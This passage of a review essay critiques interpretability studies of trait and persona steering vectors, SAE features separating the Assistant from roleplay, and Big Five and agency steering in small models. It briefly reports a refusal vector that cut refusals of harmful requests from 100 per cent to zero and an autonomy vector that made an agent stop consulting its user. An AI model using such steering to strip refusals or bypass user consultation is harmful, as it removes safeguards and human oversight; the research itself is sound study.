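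*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) takes a similar approach with a vector for the user's role in a conversation. Vectors for most traits typical of an assistant, such as being accommodating or cooperative, had modest negative cosines with it. The paper relies on the consistency of the signs, but the signs are not independent if the trait vectors share a component. In *The Assistant Axis*, four to seven components accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among vectors for 240 traits. The first component ran roughly from calm and conscientious to flippant and impulsive. A vector for almost any undesirable trait may therefore also make a model less like the Assistant.

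### Features for speakers

Danilov and colleagues used SAE features to compare three settings in Gemma-3-4B. In the first, the model answered as the Assistant. In the second, it played a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In the third, it wrote stories in which a character expressed an emotion.

They rewrote 100 everyday messages to express each of 25 emotions toward the model, the user or someone else, and did this for the Assistant and each of the four personas. That gave 7,500 samples per speaker, and 5,000 story requests brought the total to 42,500. They recorded features at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I", where they expected to find information about the speaker.

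They started with 11,755, 31,357 and 26,364 features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34 layers. They removed features that were active in too few samples, that were about equally active everywhere, or that disappeared when they reworded the prompt. Of the rest, they kept only those with consistent steering effects according to the judge model steerinterp. The table gives the main groups that remained.

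| Group | Effect of steering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | More vivid and literary writing | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | A particular manner, such as formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | A recurring subject, such as dogs or teaching | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | The Assistant's habits or identity | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| All features kept | | 108 | 225 | 196 |

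Roughly half of the features fell outside these groups, mostly because they affected only grammar and layout or had no clear, consistent effect. Tone and concept features were rare at layer 9 and common later, so the model seems to determine the kind of speaker before the tone and concepts.

The Assistant-inducing features changed in a similar way across layers. At layer 9, four of them could replace a character with the Assistant, which then discussed how it would play the part. By layer 17, most added a single habit, such as offering help or comforting the user, without removing the character. One of the two at layer 22 represented the narrow idea of Gemma as a language model made by Google.

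### The Assistant behind the characters

Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its average strength there was at least half its highest average in any setting. By this measure, the Assistant setting shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the roleplay setting at the three layers, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the story setting.

Features for the Assistant's habits were active in 82 per cent of Assistant samples and 57 per cent of roleplay samples on average. A feature for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for every speaker, including the dog. In stories, features for the Assistant's habits and identity were active in at most 2.2 per cent of samples, with one exception. Danilov and colleagues conclude that roleplay personas keep a core of the Assistant that story characters lack.

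The personas also resembled the Assistant in different ways. Jane shared the most tone and concept features with it, while the robot had the strongest Assistant-inducing features. A single measure of distance from the Assistant would hide this difference.

Two narrative features at layer 9 distinguished the Assistant from roleplay and stories. Feature 4360 was active in 8 per cent of Assistant samples, at least 91 per cent of samples for each persona and all the requested stories. Feature 133 was active in 4 per cent of Assistant samples, 45 per cent of Jane's and nearly all the other roleplay and story samples. Adding either feature made the writing more literary and the characters deeper, while subtracting them made the model sound like the Assistant attempting a part. Danilov and colleagues call the state in which these features are active Immersive Simulation Mode. They found no separate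 feature for the Assistant's way of speaking, so its ordinary tone seems to appear when the immersive features are inactive.

To connect these features to the single-axis account, they built their own axis from the Assistant to the four personas. Subtracting eleven narrative features, including the two immersive ones, restored the Assistant's manner. Adding them generally moved later activations towards the personas, and by more than their cosines with the axis predicted. At the layer where it was largest, each feature's extra effect was 1.0 to 3.7 times the standard deviation for random SAE features. A value of 1.0 is weak evidence, especially when taken from the most favourable layer, but the higher values suggest that several features contribute to movement along one axis.

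The immersive mode can also appear without a request for roleplay. Feature 133 was active in 23 per cent of Assistant samples where the user expressed stress and 16 per cent where the user expressed anger. Similarly, *The Assistant Axis* found that models drifted away from the Assistant in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, but much less in coding or writing tasks.

### How the design shapes the result

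The filter for features that are about equally active everywhere partly creates the gap between stories and the other settings. Danilov and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activity over six categories (the Assistant, the four personas and stories):

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the feature is active in category $i$, divided by the sum of those frequencies across all categories. The filter removes any feature with $H$ above 0.95. A feature that is always active for the Assistant and all four personas, but never in stories, has an entropy of 0.90, so it stays. If it is also active in more than about 17 per cent of stories, the filter removes it. The filter therefore tends to remove features that all three settings share and keep those shared only by the Assistant and the personas.

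This cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly all the habit and identity features were far below 17 per cent in stories. But the study cannot rule out that story characters share something important with the Assistant.

The emotional messages are a more serious problem, because the model replies to a user who is expressing an emotion in the Assistant and roleplay settings, but the story requests contain no such user. A feature for comforting an upset person would therefore look like part of an Assistant core even if it only reflected the situation. Steering most of the habit features changed roleplay characters but not story characters. This fits Danilov and colleagues' conclusion, but a habit such as offering the user help has little place in a story. A fairer comparison would have Jane comfort the same upset person in a conversation and in a story.

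The identity features are harder to explain this way, because being upset does not make a user's message about AI. A feature for being an artificial construct was active in 47 to 99 per cent of samples for each persona.

None of the four personas is malicious, so the study does not show whether a villain would keep the Assistant core. The replies were only 50 tokens long, and the core might fade later in a longer reply. Features had to be active in at least 40 per cent of samples, or 60 per cent for "you" and "I", which favours constant habits over occasional ones. Different thresholds would change the exact feature counts.

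Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis in Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE trained by a different group. The Assistant and roleplay settings shared 45, 27 and 34 features at three layers, while the Assistant and story settings shared 0, 2 and 4. A single immersion feature was active in none of the Assistant samples, almost all the roleplay samples and all the requested stories. When they subtracted it, the model's elven archivist character introduced herself as an expert in information management. The result therefore does not depend on one model or SAE, but the replication used the same messages, personas and main thresholds, so it does not resolve the problems with the design.

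They also held ten-turn conversations with both models. On emotional prompts, the immersive feature was strong in Gemma from the first turn, but in Llama it started at zero and reached the level seen in roleplay by the fourth turn. They had chosen the 12 emotional prompts because these triggered the mode in Gemma, so the difference between the models is less striking than it looks. The gradual rise in Llama is more informative, since neutral conversations produced almost no rise.

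### Three attention heads for persona and style

A trait vector may mostly represent style if the same parts of a model produce very different traits. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, tested six: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless. They computed a difference in means for the output of each attention head and scored each head by its contribution to the vector for the whole attention layer:

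$$s_i = u_i \cdot v_{\text{attn}}, \qquad v_{\text{attn}} = \sum_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is what head $i$ adds to the difference between answers with and without the trait. The scores add up to the squared length of $v_{\text{attn}}$, so a high score means a head accounts for much of the vector. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and three in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B were among their model's top contributors for all six traits. Izawa and colleagues call these heads Style Modulation Heads.

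Steering through any of these heads strengthened the traits, although the most effective head depended on the trait. In Qwen, switching off the three heads and then high-scoring heads in two other layers sharply reduced the traits that prompts had induced, while switching off random heads did not. Scores for coherence and general knowledge stayed stable, so the heads seem fairly specific to persona and style.

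The six traits could still have different directions, because an attention head can write many different vectors. The same three heads could write one vector for "evil" and another for "humorous". All the traits also came from system prompts, and attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so these heads may carry the description of a persona from the prompt into the answer. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same heads matter in a model that became malicious through fine-tuning, with no persona in the prompt.

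There is also some evidence for Izawa and colleagues' conclusion that harmful answers involve more than style. Steering only these heads gave the best balance between expressing the trait and staying coherent in 20 of 24 comparisons, but three of the four exceptions came from making Llama more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Steering models towards harmful traits through these heads also sometimes lowered scores for knowledge and following instructions more than ordinary steering did. In two larger models, such heads were spread over several layers, so the result with three heads may be limited to small models.

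### Which styles steering can produce

If tone can get into a trait vector, it helps to know which tones a vector can produce. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) applied the usual method to 36 writing styles in the same two small models. They tuned the layer and strength for each style while keeping the text coherent.

Steering worked well in both models for bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. It worked badly for rhyme, screenplays, tweets, third-person narration, conditional sentences and a question-and-answer format. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that models already tend to use and that affect the whole text.

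This method probably fails to steer rhyme because it ignores position. It averages over all the tokens of an answer, which removes information about where something happens, and then adds the same vector at every token. That suits formality, which applies to every sentence, but a rhyme has to come at the end of a line and match an earlier word. The model may therefore still represent rhyme even though this method can't steer it.

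This result is a problem for trait vectors because formality, informality and emphasis can easily accompany a trait in prompted answers, and they are also among the styles that steer most reliably. If a vector for "evil" also encodes a dramatic or stilted manner, steering with it could plausibly reproduce that manner.

The vectors also worked less well on new tasks. Subbiah and colleagues extracted them from short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them while the models summarised documents and wrote emails. Many styles became much weaker, including headings and second-person narration, while tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may be due to scoring, because a different judge model rated the new tasks on a different scale. Still, the researchers warn against relying on such vectors to monitor text unlike the text used to build them.

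Combining styles caused further losses. With two vectors, the average style score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles. The methods that kept the text coherent often let one style dominate. Zeng and colleagues found similar losses with some pairs of trait vectors.

### Separating the trait from the performance

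In the usual method for computing a trait vector, both sets of answers are generated with system prompts, so the subtraction removes the effect of simply having a system prompt. It does not remove the effect of roleplay if only one set requires much of it. A chat model can give kind answers in its ordinary voice, but it may have to play a villain to give evil ones. The evil answers would then activate immersive and narrative features that the kind answers do not. Like any component that several vectors share, this roleplay component can also make unrelated traits look similar.

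None of these studies measured how much of an "evil" vector comes from immersion. A simple check would be to compare how strongly Danilov and colleagues' immersive features activate in the two sets of answers. If they are much stronger in the evil answers, the vector contains roleplay.

Better controls would vary the trait and the roleplay separately. Researchers could collect answers from a villain, a hero, a callous assistant and a kind assistant, and average the effect of the trait over both settings:

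$$v_{\text{trait}} = \tfrac12\big[(h_{\text{villain}} - h_{\text{hero}}) + (h_{\text{callous}} - h_{\text{kind}})\big]$$

If roleplay adds the same component to the villain and the hero, subtracting one from the other removes it. The two differences in brackets should also be nearly equal, both as vectors and in their effects, if cruelty is one component that combines freely with roleplay. If they differ, cruelty in a character is partly different from cruelty in the Assistant. The callous assistant may be difficult to obtain, since chat models often refuse to behave badly as the Assistant. For the roleplayed difference, angel and demon would be a practical pair because they are about equally far from the Assistant.

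This design does not control for tone, because villains may still sound more menacing than heroes. Researchers could have another model rewrite the answers in the same plain prose, keeping the advice unchanged, and compute the vector from the original model's activations as it reads the rewritten answers. If the new vector still makes the model give cruel advice, the original tone was not needed to obtain a vector with that effect.

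A third option is to remove unwanted directions after collecting the activations. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) does this to separate persona from content. In iterative nullspace projection, researchers train a linear classifier to recognise a property, remove the direction it uses, and repeat until linear classifiers can no longer recognise the property. The paper also tests whether linear and nonlinear classifiers can still recover the persona from the content part on new examples, and measures how much of the difference in means remains there. The same checks would suit roleplay and tone.

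Removing too much is also risky because roleplay may be part of how a trait works. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that represents how much a model likes a task. The direction was strongly active for creative writing when the model was the Assistant, and for writing a phishing email when the model had an evil persona. If a persona changes what a model represents as desirable, removing everything related to personas could remove the malice too.

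Whichever control researchers use, they need to test behaviour in a way that tone cannot affect. Strategic games are useful because a move can be scored without reading the model's prose. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering can affect a model's rhetoric and its strategy differently. A vector that encodes only a villain's tone should make the model's messages more threatening but leave its moves unchanged.

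## Agency and neuroticism vectors rebuilt from features

If an "evil" vector also contains roleplay and a dramatic tone, a few well-chosen features might produce the same behaviour without them. Researchers have tried building vectors for traits such as autonomy and neuroticism from features. The number of features needed depends on whether the aim is to account for the vector's length or to change the model's behaviour.

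### A vector built from a probe

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) studied five traits that matter when Qwen 3.5-35B carries out tasks with tools: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (willingness to try new and uncertain approaches) and deference. Each of the model's activations consists of 2,048 numbers.

Yap wrote about 300 pairs of prompts per trait, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. An SAE gave the feature strengths at the last token of each prompt. Yap then trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and used the probe's weights to add up the decoder directions:

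$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i f_i(x) + b, \qquad v = \sum_i w_i\, d_i = W_{\text{dec}}\,w$$

A feature's weight here is how much it helps the probe, whereas in a difference in means it is how much more active the feature is when the trait is present.

In the autonomy vector, 48 of the SAE's 16,384 features account for half of the squared length, and 228 account for 90 per cent. The tool-use vector is the most spread out, with 113 features accounting for half and 462 for 90 per cent. If the decoder directions were at right angles to each other, a vector made from the top 48 autonomy features would have a cosine of 0.71 with the full vector, and one made from the top 228 would have a cosine of 0.95.

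These counts are small partly because of the method. The SAE allows at most 64 features to be active on a token, and Yap's regression gives no weight to features that were never active on the prompts. Yap also didn't steer with the top 48 features alone, so it is unclear how many are needed to produce the behaviour.

### Asking the user or acting

Yap tested the vectors on 50 tasks in which the model could run code, search the web, read files, write files or ask the user a question. Yap ran each task under one unsteered condition and 35 steered ones, for 1,800 runs in total. Without steering, 78 per cent of the model's tool calls were questions to the user, and it used no tools in 38 per cent of runs. Adding the autonomy vector at strength 2 lowered the average number of questions per run from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised the average number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The vector had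 no detectable effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing its output, so it seems to work mainly by changing how the model reads the task.

The table gives each vector's effect on four of Yap's five measures, as Cohen's $d$. The effect on the fifth, deference, always equals the effect on autonomy with the opposite sign.

| Vector added | Autonomy | Risk | Tool use | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
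| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 | −0.49 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.47 | 0.25 | −0.52 |

All five vectors raised autonomy and lowered deference, so Yap concludes that the model has one "agency axis", running from asking the user to acting independently. The vectors are almost perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.086, but this is consistent with Yap's conclusion because perpendicular vectors can have the same effect a few layers later. Most of the cosines are also hard to interpret, because only the tool-use and risk vectors come from the same layer.

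The scoring is a bigger problem. A run scores 1 for autonomy if the model never asks the user anything and 1 for deference if it asks at least once, so any vector that raises one score must lower the other. Yap acknowledges this but points out that the tool-use and risk measures are counted separately and also rise.

Another flaw in the autonomy measure is that it counts a run in which the model does nothing as fully autonomous. This explains why the persistence and risk vectors have the highest autonomy scores. Both score 1.29, which is what the formula gives if 54 per cent of unsteered runs and all steered runs contained no questions. But these two vectors barely increased other tool calls, and they made runs shorter. Yap reports that 70 per cent of runs with the risk vector had no tool calls. Both vectors seem to have made the model less active rather than more independent.

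Adding the deference vector made the model less deferential by Yap's measure. This may be because the prompts defined deference as following instructions literally, holding back suggestions and not challenging the user. A model that behaves this way could easily ask fewer questions, so the measure may not match the trait.

The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors provide better evidence for a shared effect, because all three replaced questions with other actions, but the actions differed. With the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at strength 3, 88 per cent were web searches. A few runs probably account for most of these searches, because the average number of calls other than questions rose from 0.30 to 4.00 with an effect size of only 0.39, which implies a pooled standard deviation of about 9.5.

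Yap reports no runs with random vectors. The unsteered model mostly asks questions, so any large disturbance might make it ask fewer. Runs with random vectors would test whether such a disturbance also makes the model act more. The results so far support the claim that three vectors share an effect, but not that a single axis underlies five traits.

### Predicting a trait and causing it

Yap's probes for risk calibration and tool use predicted almost the same share of the variation on new prompts ($R^2$ of 0.795 and 0.792). Both probes used the same SAE at the same layer, and their vectors had similar lengths. But Yap reports that the tool-use vector redirected the model towards other actions, while the risk vector only suppressed its behaviour. Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts the trait without causing it.

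The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Yap writes that the risk vector never increased the number of actions, but the table above shows it had an effect of 0.26 on tool use, compared with 0.62 for the tool-use vector at the same strength. With 50 runs per condition, each figure has a standard error of about 0.2. The risk vector also had a large effect on how often the model asked questions.

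There is stronger evidence for the general point. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class. When $\lambda$ is very large, the formula gives $\Delta\mu$, but when $\lambda$ is small, it corrects for the variation within each class, which usually makes a better probe.

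The best probe for a trait can be a poor steering vector. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first equal to the trait plus formality and the second to formality alone. The best probe is $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number removes the formality. If both classes are equally formal on average, their means differ only in the first number, so the difference in means points along $(1, 0)$. Adding either vector strengthens the trait, but adding $(1, -1)$ also makes the text less formal.

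Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference in means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

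This may explain the weak effect of Yap's risk vector. Yap's regression gives weights of the same form as $w_\lambda$, calculated from feature strengths instead of activations. All five vectors could therefore be better at predicting traits than causing them. A difference-in-means vector for risk calibration might have steered the model well, but Yap did not test one.

The gap also appears within a single task. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined models' errors on medical questions and found no correlation ($r = -0.002$) between a probe's confidence about a question and how much steering changed the answer.

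Risk may be especially difficult because a model's description of its attitude to risk and its choices can depend on different directions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions that changed self-reports were geometrically separate from those that changed behaviour, and that several separable components could change each. Vectors based on risk dispositions kept an average of 72 per cent of their effect on self-reports when one other family of self-report directions was removed, but only 7 per cent when all the other families were removed together. A test that removes one component at a time could therefore miss how much a trait vector depends on what the components share.

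### Rebuilding a neuroticism vector

An informal experiment on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, tested how many features it takes to change behaviour. It used partial rebuilds of a vector for neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and emotionally unstable.

The experimenter had fine-tuned the model on system prompts that set each of the Big Five traits as a number, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. The neuroticism vector was a difference in means between prompts with anxious language and prompts with calm language. Its steering slope, the rate at which the judged neuroticism of the answers rises with steering strength, was 1.27 (95 per cent interval about 0.77 to 1.76).

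The experimenter then rebuilt the vector from its largest SAE components. Eight features were evidently enough for a clear effect, with a slope of 0.88. The slope was 2.08 with 32 features and 1.09 with 128. The 128-feature version had a cosine of 0.81 with the original, so it captured about two thirds of the squared length.

The ranking of the three rebuilds is much less certain. The slopes for 8 and 128 features both fall within the interval for the original vector, and the experimenter gave no intervals for the rebuilds. The 32-feature rebuild may have worked best because it left out parts that weaken the effect, but differences in vector length or random variation could also explain the result. The experimenter did not compare these rebuilds with ones made from random features.

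The experiment had begun with a different set of features, whose strength closely followed the neuroticism number in the system prompt, with correlations of up to about 0.9. Steering with these features had little or no reliable effect, even though they appeared to control the trait. The 32 largest components of the neuroticism vector included none of them, but did include 11 of the features that distinguished anxious language from calm language.

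This is a good example of a feature that responds to a description of a trait without producing the trait, but the experiment's design limits how much it shows. In 90 answers generated with ten settings, the number in the prompt had a correlation of −0.015 with the neuroticism of the answer. The model had apparently not learned to act on the number, so there was little reason to expect features that respond to it to control behaviour. The overlap of 11 features is also unsurprising, because the experimenter chose both the features and the vector by contrasting anxious and calm text.

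The same experimenter found no such gap for refusal. Of the top 32 features that detected harmful requests, 13 were shared with the refusal vector, and steering with that vector lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero. How many of the features that predict a behaviour also help cause it can therefore range from almost none to many, depending on the behaviour.

A vector can also steer a model towards a concept without containing the feature that seems to match that concept. Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in *Behavior Is Not Representation*. The matching feature was among the top 20 components at most 0.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The vectors with the strongest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to their matching features.

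This counts against the idea that a steering vector works by adding one feature whose label matches the trait. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the vector combines several features, because a concept may be spread over many features or labelled inaccurately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each feature corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Steering with a single feature still generally affected several concepts, including ones the feature did not detect.

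### Big Five traits from selected features

Some traits can be steered with a single feature. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with one selected feature for each Big Five trait, and compared this with steering by a difference in means. The model gave advice in everyday situations by choosing between answers that reflected high or low levels of the trait.

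The table gives the percentage of valid answers that chose the high-trait option. Where there are two numbers, the first is for adding the vector or feature and the second for subtracting it. The fourth column gives the percentage of answers that were valid when steering with the difference in means.

| Trait | Unsteered | Difference in means | Valid answers | Single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
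| Agreeableness | 70.5 | 80.7 / 42.2 | 99 / 99 | 78.5 / 62.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.0 | 71.5 / 76.3 | 93 / 80 | 90.4 / 82.9 |
| Extraversion | 44.6 | 29.5 / 14.3 | 92 / 86 | 66.1 / 39.7 |
| Neuroticism | 21.2 | 92.9 / 12.7 | 14 / 28 | 44.1 / 10.2 |
| Openness | 52.1 | 61.4 / 35.2 | 94 / 97 | 54.4 / 51.6 |

The single features moved every trait in the intended direction, and at least 94 per cent of the answers remained valid. The difference in means had a much larger effect on agreeableness and openness, but it lowered conscientiousness and extraversion whether the researchers added or subtracted it. For neuroticism, it mostly made the model repeat itself.

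The design of the comparison favoured the features. Zhang and colleagues chose each feature after testing how well it steered, then applied the difference in means at that feature's layer, which may not have been the best layer for the vector. They also used one fixed strength for the difference in means, taken from an earlier study of a different model. A lower strength might have changed neuroticism without degrading the answers. The strength of the feature steering is uncertain. The January version of the paper reports five times the feature's highest recorded activation, while the July version reports identical scores at one times that activation.

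Three psychologists checked 723 candidate features and agreed that 138, or 19 per cent, steered the model in the intended way. One rejected feature was active in 88 per cent of conscientious reactions and 10 per cent of careless ones, but the model's answer to a test question stayed "calm and focused" at every steering strength. The answer was already conscientious, so adding the feature had little room to improve it, but subtracting the feature should have changed it.

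The selected features also affected social skills. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised the model's score for expressive skill from 45 to 52 per cent and lowered its score for managing details from 50 to 41 per cent. Some results fit the traits less well, such as the fall in creative skill from 63 to 47 per cent when the agreeableness feature was strengthened. A single SAE feature can evidently have effects almost as broad as those of a trait vector, so finding a feature for a trait does not necessarily break the trait into smaller parts.

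Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, used several features per trait in the same model, with a different SAE. They strengthened features more active in high-trait text and weakened those more active in low-trait text. They used a grid search to choose how many features of each kind to change and how strongly, balancing similarity to sample texts against performance on a general knowledge test.

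The search chose 13 features for extraversion (9 strengthened and 4 weakened) and 39 for conscientiousness (18 strengthened and 21 weakened). For openness it strengthened 25, the upper limit of the initial search, so a wider search might have chosen more. Courtis and Hu suggest that extraversion is more concentrated in the model than the other traits. However, 13 is only the number that scored best in this search, and Zhang and colleagues had already changed extraversion with one feature.

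Human judges identified the steered trait most often for conscientiousness (98 per cent of cases) and least often for openness (30 per cent). Courtis and Hu did not compare their method with plain trait vectors.

Neither study measured whether steering one trait changed the other four. It may, because Bhandari and colleagues found that the steering directions for the Big Five depend on each other geometrically, according to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026). *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) derived Big Five directions from the questionnaire scores of 406 fictional characters. Some of these directions shifted the model's answers to forced-choice questions, but the effect disappeared once the prompt described a character. A feature or vector that changes a personality score in a short test may therefore have little influence when the prompt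 already gives the model a character.
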